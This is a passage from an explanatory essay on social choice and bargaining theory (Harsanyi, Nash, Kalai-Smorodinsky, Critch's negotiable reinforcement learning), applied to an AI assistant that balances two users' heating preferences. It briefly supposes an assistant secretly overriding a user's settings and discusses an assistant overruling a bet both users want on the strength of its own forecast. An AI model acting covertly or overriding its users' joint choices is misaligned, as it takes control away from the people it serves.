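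The economist Amartya Sen built a general theory on this kind of equivalence in 1970. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions (Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*). Sen traced the difficulty to a lack of information, so he started from numerical utilities instead of rankings and specified which changes to the numbers should make no difference. When we treat more changes as irrelevant, we assume that fewer comparisons between utilities are meaningful.

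These declarations can settle which outcomes are equally good. Suppose we can compare the sizes of Ana's and Ben's gains but not the zero points of their scales, and that it doesn't matter who gets which number. We can then subtract 6 from all of Ana's numbers, which turns A and the lottery into (4, 0) and (0, 4). These differ only in who gets the 4, so A and the lottery must be equally good. d'Aspremont and Gevers use a general version of this argument, which they credit to John Milnor, to prove that the sum is the only rule that meets these assumptions and favours any change that benefits everybody.

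Suppose instead that the zero points are fixed and the units are arbitrary. Doubling Ben's numbers turns B and the lottery into (8, 6) and (6, 8), which are also mirror images, so the two must be equally good, as they are under the product rule. The general theorem covers continuous rankings that always place an outcome higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If changing each person's zero point separately makes no difference to such a ranking, it must be a weighted sum. If all utilities are positive and changing each person's unit separately makes no difference, it must be a weighted Nash rule. The second result follows from the first by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

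The minimum requires another kind of comparison, between people's levels of utility, to identify who is worse off. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares the sum with *leximin*, which maximises the lowest utility and breaks ties by the next lowest. Both rules satisfy the paper's conditions of anonymity, Pareto dominance and independence from other options, but the sum relies on comparing gains and leximin on comparing levels. The paper acknowledges that the sum shows no concern for how utility levels are distributed, and attributes this to the assumption that we can't compare levels.

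Being able to compare both gains and levels still isn't enough to justify the product's curves. Roberts considers a rule that treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If there is no natural zero, we may stretch or shrink everybody's scale around 10, so (9, 12) and (6, 18) must also be as good as (10, 10). In each case, one person gains two units for every unit the other loses. This rate stays the same at every distance from equality, so such a rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. The product does become more averse, because the disagreement point gives it a zero.

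The disagreement point also explains how the Nash rule avoids a second impossibility result. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not get around Arrow's theorem if we cannot compare strength of feeling between people. One of Arrow's conditions is that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on what people think of those two. (Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's condition of the same name.) Roberts points out that strength of preference can be measured only with at least three outcomes. The Nash rule always uses a third outcome, because comparing B with the lottery requires knowing what Ana and Ben get when the heating is off.

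Multiplying rewards requires a zero point, which RLHF data doesn't supply because human comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If developers multiply rewards directly, adding 2 to everybody's numbers turns B into (10, 5) and the lottery into (8, 6). Their products are then 50 and 48, so they no longer tie. Xiong and Singh fix the zero by assuming that a known base policy has the same expected reward on every objective. This convention is workable, but it has the same effect as choosing a disagreement point, and adding rewards instead of multiplying them wouldn't require it.

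*Relative utilitarianism* keeps the sum but standardises the units, setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 before adding. For Ana and Ben, this selects B with 1.23, against 1 for A and 1 for C. D'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection that including another outcome, one everybody considers the worst, can change which outcome ranks first. If a burst pipe is also possible, worth −10 to Ana and −1 to Ben, the values are restandardised and C, which gives Ben a cool evening, wins with 1.5, against 1.4 for B. The burst pipe does not change the Nash and KS solutions.

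Rules that use only rankings have a more serious problem, because they can favour a less even division when everyone has an equal claim. The Borda rule is one of these, and ordinary RLHF reproduces its rankings under idealised conditions. In an example from the 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers, three selfish people have equal claims to a cake, but every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. The other two always want the first person to have less, so the Borda rule ranks shares of 10%, 45% and 45% above shares of 30%, 35% and 35%. If utility is proportional to cake, the sum of utilities is the same for both divisions, and the product is higher for the more even one.

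### When the units carry real information

Ignoring units is a drawback if one person really does have much more at stake. The forum post *the geometric importance of side payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for $0.01, and Bob can exchange each for $10,000,000. Both value money in proportion to its amount, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash and KS solutions give them 50 tokens each, just as they would if Bob's tokens were worth $0.02 each. Alice ends up with $0.50 and Bob with $500 million.

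If Bob can pay Alice, he can take all 100 tokens, exchange them for $1 billion, and give her $500 million. He then has as much as before, and she has a billion times more. According to the post, the bargaining rules were sound and the mistake was to leave payments off the list of options. With payments, the frontier is a straight line on which the two amounts add up to $1 billion, and both bargaining solutions select the midpoint. The sum of dollars is the same everywhere on this line, so the utilitarian rule rates an equal split and one that leaves Alice with nothing as equally good.

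Readers of the post disagreed about whether the equal split is fair. One objected that Alice would get the same $500 million if she could exchange tokens as profitably as Bob, so Bob gets no credit for his better rate. Another argued that she shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could get without payments. The author replied that the $1 billion cannot exist without both people's consent, and that Alice's poor exchange rate is irrelevant because no sensible plan would use it.

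That reply depends on the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob each started with 50 tokens, Bob could get $500 million without her. Splitting only the additional gain would leave her with about $250 million and him with about $750 million.

Payments make it possible to compare people again, but only by their willingness to pay. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that this favours the rich, who tend to lose less well-being with each dollar they give up. If Ana outbids Ben for a warm evening, she may care more about the temperature, or she may just have more money. This problem doesn't arise in the token example, where both are assumed to value money in the same simple way.

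Pivato proposes making rough comparisons of how well off people are where those comparisons are uncontroversial. For example, someone who is healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever, even if nobody can say by how much. He shows that very weak assumptions like this can narrow the Pareto frontier considerably. They would probably not settle a dispute over heating, where both people are reasonably comfortable, but they could help an AI weigh one user's convenience against another's medical emergency.

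### Different treatment, identical utilities

The rules in this section also treat two policies as equivalent whenever every party's utility is the same under both. Suppose one assistant reaches (7, 3.5) by a lottery that Ana and Ben agreed to, and another by secretly overriding Ben's settings. Every rule gives the two policies the same score if Ben never finds out and his measured utility is the same, but they are no longer equivalent if he finds out and minds, because his utility then falls.

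The economist John Hicks coined the word *welfarism* for the view that only utilities count, which he was criticising. The view follows from *Pareto indifference*, the seemingly harmless condition that two outcomes are equally good if they give each person the same utility. If the open and secret policies do this, any consistent ranking that satisfies the condition must place them in the same position relative to every other policy, so how the assistant behaved cannot affect where they rank. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, for any given set of utilities, Pareto indifference is equivalent to ranking outcomes by their utilities alone.

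Under welfarism, a rule can also treat two lotteries as equally good when only one of them guarantees an equal result. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two twins gets a benefit worth 1, and another decides whether both get it or neither does. Each twin has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases, so any rule that uses only expected utilities must treat the two tosses as equally good. Many people prefer the second, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note, because the twins always end up equal. An AI could capture this preference by scoring each possible result by the lower of the twins' utilities and then averaging the scores, which gives 0 for the first toss and 0.5 for the second. Scoring each result by the sum of their utilities would still give 1 for both.

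Sen came to doubt that any welfarist rule was satisfactory, and proposed judging outcomes by people's *capabilities*, or what they are able to do and be. This avoids relying on reported satisfaction but still requires comparisons between people. Pivato points out that somebody has to combine health, freedom, wealth and much else into one index, and justify using it for people with very different goals. Given such an index, an AI could add or multiply people's scores as it would utilities, with the same indifference curves.

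Designers can also protect a right, whatever the utilities, by removing the policies that violate it before they apply any rule. Under the KS solution, this can shift the compromise between the remaining policies. If they removed programme A because Ben has a right to some cool air each evening, the KS solution would shift just as it did when the boiler could no longer run A.

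## Must a rational AI simply add up everyone's utility?

Even if only utilities count, an AI still has to combine them, and there is a famous argument for adding them. Philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism but took the adding for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi (1955) gave the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, where he derived the adding from assumptions that don't mention it.

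### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi made three assumptions, which Epstein and Segal (1992) restate in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected-utility theory.
- The group's preferences between lotteries follow it too.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. When an AI decides for the group, the group's preferences are the ones the AI acts on.

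We can see why from Ana and Ben's assistant. Let V be the utility that the assistant itself assigns to an outcome, with V = 0 when the heating is off. Write V(A) as 10a and V(C) as 7b, where a and b can be any numbers. Now compare two lotteries:

- B with probability 1/2, and otherwise no heating;
- A with probability 2/5, C with probability 3/14, and otherwise no heating.

Each lottery gives Ana 4 and Ben 1.5. Both people are indifferent between the two, so the assistant must be indifferent as well. It values each lottery at its expected utility, so

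½V(B) = 2/5 × 10a + 3/14 × 7b = 4a + 1.5b,

and therefore V(B) = 8a + 3b. Once the assistant has valued A and C, it has no freedom left in valuing B. Its utility is always a times Ana's plus b times Ben's, and a similar pair of lotteries settles the value of any other outcome.

If the assistant also prefers every change that helps one person and hurts nobody, both weights must be positive. The theorem doesn't otherwise fix the weights, so it doesn't settle how Ana's units of utility compare with Ben's. But the assistant must trade her utility against his at the same rate everywhere. It runs A if a/b is above 1.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and C if it is below 0.5.

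Some critics deny that this supports utilitarianism as a moral theory. These utilities represent which gambles a person would accept, and Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that they may not measure how well off the person is.

### How an exception can hurt everybody

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want after more reflection.) The post argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone. It also argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect, though many people would like the AI to value equality for its own sake.

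Suppose the assistant adds Ana's and Ben's utilities but gives B a bonus of 1 for being even-handed, so it values A at 10, B at 12 and C at 7. It must choose between two lotteries. The first gives an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of no heating, and the second gives a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of C. Ana and Ben both prefer the second, which gives Ana an expected utility of 6.5 instead of 6.4 and Ben 2.45 instead of 2.4. But the assistant values the first at 9.6 and the second at 8.95, so it chooses the first against both their wishes.

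*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that even if a designer tolerates mild cases of this kind, the AI's utility must stay close to a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose that whenever everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the AI's utility for the first is lower by at most ε. This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum plus a constant stays within ε/2 of the AI's utility for every lottery. In the example, the worst violation is about 0.81, so the assistant's utility is never more than about 0.41 away from a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights of about 1.08 for Ana and 1.12 for Ben.

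The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the range of the AI's utilities. In one of Nascimento's examples, two people want opposite things and the group's ranking depends on a distinction that neither cares about. No weighted sum approximates that ranking closely enough to be useful.

Nascimento keeps Harsanyi's assumption that the group maximises expected utility. A designer who wants to move well away from adding utilities, without overruling unanimous preferences, therefore has to give up that assumption. The disputed part is the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, an AI that finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M must also find a given chance of L at least as good as the same chance of M, if the remaining chance leads to the same third lottery in both cases.

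### Splitting $100

Suppose an AI assistant is helping Ana and Ben split a $100 refund on their heating bill. They get nothing if they can't agree, and each person's utility equals the number of dollars they receive. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight w on Ana's and 1 − w on Ben's. This sum is linear in Ana's share, so she gets all $100 if w is 0.51, and Ben gets it all if w is 0.49. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move all the money. At exactly 0.5, the assistant is indifferent between all splits, including those that leave one of them with nothing. No weights make it prefer a compromise to both extremes.

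The weighted Nash rule maximises x^w (100 − x)^(1 − w), where x is Ana's share in dollars and w is her weight. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives w/x = (1 − w)/(100 − x), so x = 100w. With weights of 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $40.

Defenders of adding can reply that people rarely value money this way. If each of them valued x dollars at √x, maximizing an equally weighted sum would split the refund evenly. But this reply doesn't work when they are dividing chances of getting something, such as a single concert ticket. Under expected utility, a 60% chance of the ticket is worth 60% as much as the ticket. The sum is therefore a straight line again, and a lottery for the ticket can never score higher than both of the possible results.

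The same thing happens with the heating. If Ana's utility has a weight of 1 and Ben's has a weight of 2, then B and C both score 14, and so does every lottery between them. The Nash, KS and egalitarian solutions therefore tie, and the assistant has no reason to choose one over the others. The weighted Nash rule can single out each of them. If the two weights add up to 1, it selects the Nash solution when Ana's weight is 1/2, the KS solution when it is 5/12, and the egalitarian solution when it is 1/3.

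Because of this flexibility, some people treat the weighted Nash rule as a rival standard of group rationality. With positive weights it always selects a point on the Pareto frontier, as the weighted sum does, and it can also favor compromise. They take Harsanyi's theorem to show that we shouldn't expect a fair agreement between people to look like one person's preferences. But some set of weights will fit any point on the frontier where everybody gains, so we learn little from the rule unless we choose the weights beforehand.

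It also breaks the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either. With equal weights, it ranks B and the lottery worth (6, 4) as equal but ranks a coin toss between them higher.

A reader of the forum post gave a more dramatic example. One agent wants the universe filled with paperclips and another wants it filled with staples. If they fight for control, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off in expectation than if they fought can't commit to either outcome. It has to prefer something like a 50-50 lottery over either one, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

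### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond had made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government cares about both citizens equally, it is indifferent about which of them gets the good, so by independence it must also be indifferent between giving it to the first and tossing the coin. Many people would strictly prefer the toss because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

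*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the problem, showing that even very weak requirements of fair chances contradict the independence axiom. Epstein and Segal replace that axiom with one they call *mixture symmetry*. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between getting the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and the reverse. They also assume that if people disagree about which of the two lotteries is better, the group strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them.

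Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these assumptions imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of people's utilities, which contains squares of utilities or products of pairs. The Nash product xy for two people is such a function as long as both gains are positive. For example, mixing B and the equally good lottery worth (6, 4) with weights of one third and two thirds gives a product of about 24.44, whichever of the two gets the one-third weight. With three people, the Nash product multiplies three utilities and generally lacks this symmetry. A preference for fair chances therefore doesn't lead to the Nash rule in general.

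Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial lotteries has very counterintuitive consequences for policy. Another problem is that if the group prefers a coin toss to giving the good to the first citizen, it seems that the group should want to toss again whenever the first citizen wins. Ana and Ben's assistant would have the same problem, because the Nash lottery scores 24.5, against 24 for B and 0 for C. If the assistant reapplied the rule after every draw, it would always draw again and never set the thermostat.

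A natural answer is that the first toss counts, because the loser has had a fair chance and a second toss would take away what the winner has fairly won. For an AI, this means applying the rule once, to whole policies, and then sticking to the result. A policy of drawing again whenever C comes up would always end in B, which the Nash rule ranked below the original lottery. The assistant does have to stick to its plan when C comes up, even though a fresh calculation at that point would favor drawing again.

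Another commenter on the forum post suggested keeping expected utility and using the coin only once. The parties agree on a point on the frontier, and a coin toss then selects an ordinary expected-utility maximiser to carry out the result. Ana and Ben could use weights of 1 and 2, so that the assistant ranks B, C and the lottery equally and has no reason to draw again. The objection in the discussion was that the parties have then made the whole decision themselves. The assistant's preferences don't explain why it should run B with probability 7/8 rather than 1/8.

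### Multiplying before or after averaging

Anyone who multiplies utilities also has to decide whether to do so before or after averaging over possible outcomes. The Nash rule multiplies people's expected utilities, so the averaging comes first. This makes it an *ex ante* rule, one that applies to people's prospects before the outcome is known. An *ex post* rule applies to the outcomes themselves, so it multiplies the utilities in each possible outcome and then averages the products.

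| Lottery | Expected utilities (Ana, Ben) | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | (8, 3) | 24 | 24 |
| B 87.5%, C 12.5% | (7, 3.5) | 24.5 | 21 |
| A 50%, C 50% | (5, 3.5) | 17.5 | 0 |
| B 10%, heating off 90% | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.24 | 2.4 |

The expected product is an ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom. Maximizing it never requires a lottery, and here it selects B. But it ranks a 10% chance of B above a coin toss between A and C, although the coin toss is far better for both people. The product of expected utilities avoids this mistake but violates independence. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids both problems.

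The difference matters when an AI makes the same kind of decision many times. If the assistant averages each person's utility over a winter and then multiplies the averages, Ben can have his cool evening one night in eight, while the other nights favor Ana. If it multiplies their utilities each evening before averaging, it looks for balance every evening. The first approach seems sensible for heating, but much less so when one bad result can't be made up for later.

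### When people disagree about the facts

So far, Ana and Ben have agreed on the probabilities. If they disagree, fixed weights can leave both worse off by their own estimates, as Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

Suppose a sensor reports every evening whether there is frost, before the assistant chooses a programme. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of frost each evening, and Ben thinks the chance is 30%. They know they disagree, and neither changes their mind. The weather doesn't affect how much they value the programmes. With equal weights, the assistant runs B whatever the sensor reports, which gives them (8, 3).

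Now suppose the assistant runs A if there is frost and C if there isn't. Ana expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 by her own estimate, and Ben expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 by his. Both prefer this to B. They have in effect bet control of the heating on the weather.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. Critch proves that no fixed weights on their utilities can produce this policy, even if the robot uses the colour to break ties.

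He then derives what a Pareto-optimal policy must do instead. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give a version of the same argument, which has four steps:

1. Calculate each party's expected utility from a policy using that party's own beliefs. Because the AI can choose between policies at random, the feasible set is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of these expectations for some starting weights that add up to 1.
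2. Imagine a coin that lands on Ana's side with a probability equal to her weight. If it does, the world works as she believes and her utility is the one to maximise. Otherwise, the same holds for Ben. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum in step 1.
3. An ideal agent facing the imaginary problem would use its observations to work out how the coin had landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Ana's side is proportional to her starting weight times the probability that she gave to what the agent has observed.
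4. The agent would maximise expected utility given those probabilities. They therefore act as the parties' current weights, and they move towards whoever predicted the observations better.

For Ana and Ben, the starting weights are 0.5 each. After one frosty evening, Ana's weight is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

Her weight is now three times Ben's, so the assistant runs A. If there had been no frost, her weight would have fallen to 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and the assistant would have run C. The bet therefore follows from Bayes' rule. If both of them treat the evenings as independent, the weights go on shifting:

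| Readings so far | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Tonight's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 75% | 25% | A |
| Frost, frost | 90% | 10% | A |
| Frost, frost, no frost | 56% | 44% | B |
| Frost, frost, no frost, no frost | 16% | 84% | C |

If Ana and Ben had the same beliefs, every reading would multiply both weights by the same number. Their ratio would never change, so the result would be the same as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

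Desai and colleagues tested the mechanism in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple simulated world in which an agent moves across a grid. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it has a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended square on each move. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had seen eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6.

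In a slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so that party's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

The researchers also tested whether the losing party might be tempted to abandon the arrangement. From each position on the agent's route, they ran 100 simulations of the future as the losing party expected it to unfold. In the world without slipping, the second party expected to do well until the agent turned, when its expectations dropped sharply. The mechanism behaved as the theorem predicts, but the experiment covered only two simulated parties on one small grid.

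The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. Critch concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She ought to revise her beliefs, and might offer him some control over the machine in return for the evidence.

The shift in weights can also be harsh. Suppose the true chance of frost is 60%, and 18 of the first 30 evenings are frosty. Ana's 90% and Ben's 30% are equally far from the truth, but her confident forecasts do worse on the evenings without frost. Her weight falls to about 3%, and the assistant runs C every evening until a long run of frosts restores it. Ana agreed to a policy that she expected to favour her, but it is still odd that she should lose nearly all her say over the heating for being a poor judge of the weather.

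### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A deeper objection is that Ana and Ben's agreement may not deserve much respect, since they agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of frost. If that chance is 60%, the bet's true expected utilities are (6, 2.8), and B would be better for both. The same problem arises at any other probability except 0% or 100%, because the bet is then a lottery between A and C, and some choice involving B is better for both people.

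The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Dietrich gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want the country to be open to the world and believe that independence will open it, while others want it to be isolated and believe that independence will isolate it. Although they all favor leaving, one group will be disappointed by the result.

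He also describes two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each values not fighting at 0. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so he expects 0.1 from the duel. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and also thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so he expects 0.85. Both want to fight. But if we average their utilities and their probabilities, the duel is worth −0.75, and the group should call it off.

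Mongin proved in 1995 that when people's beliefs differ, a group generally can't both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference. Critch keeps unanimity and lets the weights change. Most economists who worked on the problem instead weakened unanimity, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimous preferences only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs.

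Averaging beliefs has its own defect, which Dietrich demonstrates with the duel. The group's decision can depend on whether it averages before or after people learn something new. The first gentleman wins if he is the stronger, and the second wins if he is the stronger or has the better weapon. Suppose both learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the group averages their beliefs first and then updates by Bayes' rule, the duel is worth about 0.08 and they should fight. If each of them updates first and the group then averages, it is worth −0.19 and they shouldn't. Dietrich shows that the order stops mattering if the group still adds utilities but combines probabilities geometrically, which means raising each person's probability to the power of that person's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling them to add up to 1.

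Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving a rule for forming the group's beliefs and a rule for weighing people's interests from the same theorem, because the first is a question of evidence and the second is a question of ethics. They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone's probabilities nearly agree. This condition is enough to derive a weighted sum of utilities, and it doesn't restrict how the group forms its beliefs.

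That freedom is useful for an AI that forecasts better than the people it serves. Ana and Ben's assistant could use its own estimate of the chance of frost, keep their weights equal, and run B. It would overrule a bet they both want, but by its own estimate it would serve both of them better. This seems right if they have asked the assistant to look after the heating. It is harder to defend if they are still deciding whether to share an assistant, as in Critch's example of two countries negotiating over a joint AI system. Each side will judge the offer by its own beliefs, and may prefer to build a separate system if the offer looks bad.

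## When do small changes move the frontier or the chosen outcome a long way?

An assistant that serves the same household for years has to cope with small changes. Ana and Ben may renegotiate how much each of them counts, one may get a better fallback, or their tastes may drift. The assistant's estimates of their utilities will also be slightly wrong. It would be worrying if an unnoticed change could turn a warm evening into a cold one.

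A small change could have a large effect because the aggregation rule jumps from one point to another on an unchanged frontier, or because the frontier itself suddenly gains or loses a large part. Changes in the weights or the disagreement point are the simpler case because they don't alter the frontier.

### Changing the weights

Let w be Ana's weight and 1 − w Ben's. At w = 0.33, the weighted sum is 4.65 for B and 4.69 for C, so the assistant runs C and Ana gets nothing. At w = 0.34, it is 4.70 for B and 4.62 for C, so the assistant runs B and Ana gets 8. The same change in w has far less effect under the weighted Nash rule.

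| Ana's weight | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | (0, 7) | (4.62, 4.69) |
| 0.34 | (8, 3) | (4.76, 4.62) |
| 0.50 | (8, 3) | (7, 3.5) |
| 0.59 | (8, 3) | (8, 3) |
| 0.61 | (10, 0) | (8, 3) |
| 0.90 | (10, 0) | (9, 1.5) |

The outcome chosen by the weighted sum jumps at w = 1/3 and w = 0.6 and stays the same between those values. Under the weighted Nash rule, Ana gets 14w until w reaches 4/7, then 8 until w reaches 0.8, and 10w after that. Under this rule, a change of 0.01 in the weights changes what Ana gets by at most 0.14 and what Ben gets by at most 0.15.

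Switching from C to B raises Ana's utility by 8 and lowers Ben's by 4, even when it barely changes the weighted sum. At w = 0.33, B scores only 0.04 below C, so a defender of the sum can call the jump harmless by the sum's own standard. But if the weights come from a negotiation or a rough judgement, nobody can seriously defend 0.33 against 0.34, and that difference decides whether Ana gets the extra 8.

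The option chosen by the weighted sum can also jump when the weights stay fixed and the options change slightly. At w = 1/3, the assistant runs B if C is worth 6.99 to Ben, but runs C if C is worth 7.01 to him. Under the Nash rule with equal weights, Ana loses less than 0.02 from the same change.

### Why the Nash outcome moves gradually

Every point on the frontier is the best one, or tied for best, under some weighted sum. Suppose (x, y) is best when Ana's weight in the sum is s and Ben's is 1 − s. The same point is then best under the weighted Nash rule if Ana's weight there is

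w = sx / (sx + (1 − s)y).

To see this, take the logarithm of the weighted Nash score, w log x + (1 − w) log y. A small gain for Ana raises it at the rate w/x, and one for Ben at the rate (1 − w)/y. With the value of w above, these rates are in the ratio s to 1 − s, so the Nash rule weighs small gains and losses at (x, y) in the same ratio as the sum does. Because the logarithm curves downwards, a point that no small move can improve is also the best point overall.

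Along the frontier from C to B, s stays at 1/3 while w rises from 0 to 4/7. At B, the outcome stays the same while s rises from 1/3 to 0.6 and w rises from 4/7 to 0.8. From B to A, s stays at 0.6 while w rises to 1. Along this route x and s never fall and y never rises, so each value of w belongs to exactly one outcome, and a small change in w moves the outcome only a short way along the frontier. The sum's outcome jumps because its weight, s, stays constant while the outcome moves from C to B and from B to A.

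A different argument shows that, for any number of parties, a tiny change in the weights can't move the weighted Nash choice far. Suppose it moved the choice from P to a distant point Q. P and Q would then have almost the same score under both sets of weights. But the rule ranks a coin toss between two different, equally good outcomes above either one, and the advantage depends on how far apart they are. The coin toss would beat both P and Q, so neither could have been the choice.

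The argument holds only if lotteries are allowed. Without them, if the only possible deals are (8, 3) and (3, 8), the assistant picks the second when Ana's weight is 0.49 and the first when it is 0.51. The argument also requires every weight to be positive, because a party with zero weight contributes nothing to the coin toss's advantage.

### Weights close to zero

Suppose the assistant hands out two refunds of $100. Only Ana can receive the first, while Ben and their friend Cara share the second, and everyone's utility equals the dollars they get. If the weights are 0.98 for Ana, 0.015 for Ben and 0.005 for Cara, the weighted Nash rule gives Ben $75 and Cara $25. Swapping Ben's and Cara's weights shifts only one hundredth of the total weight, but it moves $50 from Ben to Cara.

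With smaller weights, an even smaller change has the same effect, because the split depends only on the ratio of Ben's weight to Cara's. When both weights are zero, all splits score equally under the rule. Whichever split the assistant then picks, the weights can approach zero along some path that leads to a different one, so no tie-breaking rule can make the outcome continuous at that point.

The designer can avoid this by holding back a little weight and sharing it equally. With n parties and a reserve of ε, each party's new weight is (1 − ε) times the old one plus ε/n. For three parties, a reserve of 0.03 guarantees each at least 0.01. If Ana starts with all the weight, Ben and Cara now get $50 each. The outcome now changes continuously for all starting weights, but it can still change fast. Moving 0.02 of the starting weight from Ana to Ben raises his share from $50 to about $75.

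The reserve is also a moral decision, because it gives every listed party some of the benefits, even one the designer meant to give none.

### Moving the disagreement point

Suppose a friend lends Ben a cool spare room, so he can count on a utility of 2 if he and Ana don't agree. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The Nash solution moves from (7, 3.5) to (5, 4.5), and the KS solution from (5.83, 4.08) to about (4.64, 4.68).

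The KS figure is based only on outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, which lowers Ana's maximum from 10 to 8.67. If her maximum stayed at 10, the KS solution would be (5, 4.5), the same as the Nash solution. The designer's definition of the ideal point made no difference before, but now it changes Ana's result by 0.36.

Both solutions change continuously. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂) and the Nash solution lies between B and C, Ana gets 7 − d₂ + d₁/2 and Ben gets 3.5 + d₂/2 − d₁/4. Each extra unit of Ben's fallback therefore gives him half a unit more and Ana one unit less. If Ana's fallback improves instead, the outcome reaches B when d₁ is 2 and stays there until d₁ is 6. So at a corner of the frontier, even large changes in the disagreement point can leave the outcome the same.

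Without lotteries, the KS approach loses this stability. Suppose a programme E, cool early and warm later, is worth (4, 5), and the assistant maximises the smaller of the two shares. B gives Ana 80% and Ben 42.9%, while E gives Ana 40% and Ben 71.4%, so the assistant runs B. If programme A's value to Ben then falls from 0 to −0.01, A leaves him below the disagreement point and no longer counts towards the ideal point. Ana's maximum drops from 10 to 8, her share under E rises to 50%, and the assistant switches to E. The value Ana receives falls from 8 to 4 because of a 0.01 change in Ben's value for a programme the assistant had not chosen. With lotteries, her maximum would have dropped by less than 0.01.

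### Random shifts

A party may want to shift the disagreement point even when it can't control the direction. In the earlier divorce example from Kapeller and Steinerberger, a court moves the disagreement point a small distance ε from (0.2, 0.1) in a random direction. On average, the Nash solution changes from (1, 0.5) to about (1 − 0.35ε, 0.5 + 0.17ε). The KS solution changes from (0.733, 0.633) to about (0.733 − 0.115ε², 0.633 + 0.057ε²). If ε is 0.05, the second party can expect to gain 0.0085 by going to court under the Nash solution, but only 0.00014 under KS.

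The Nash figure is large mainly because the example's disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1), where the Nash solution only just reaches the corner of the frontier at (1, 0.5). Half of the small shifts in the disagreement point move the solution away from the corner, to the second party's benefit, and the other half do nothing because the first party can't get more than 1. If the disagreement point were (0.1, 0.1), the Nash solution would be (0.95, 0.525), and the effects of small shifts would cancel out exactly. At (0.3, 0.1), small shifts would have no effect. At both of these points, the Nash solution moves less on average than KS, which still moves slightly.

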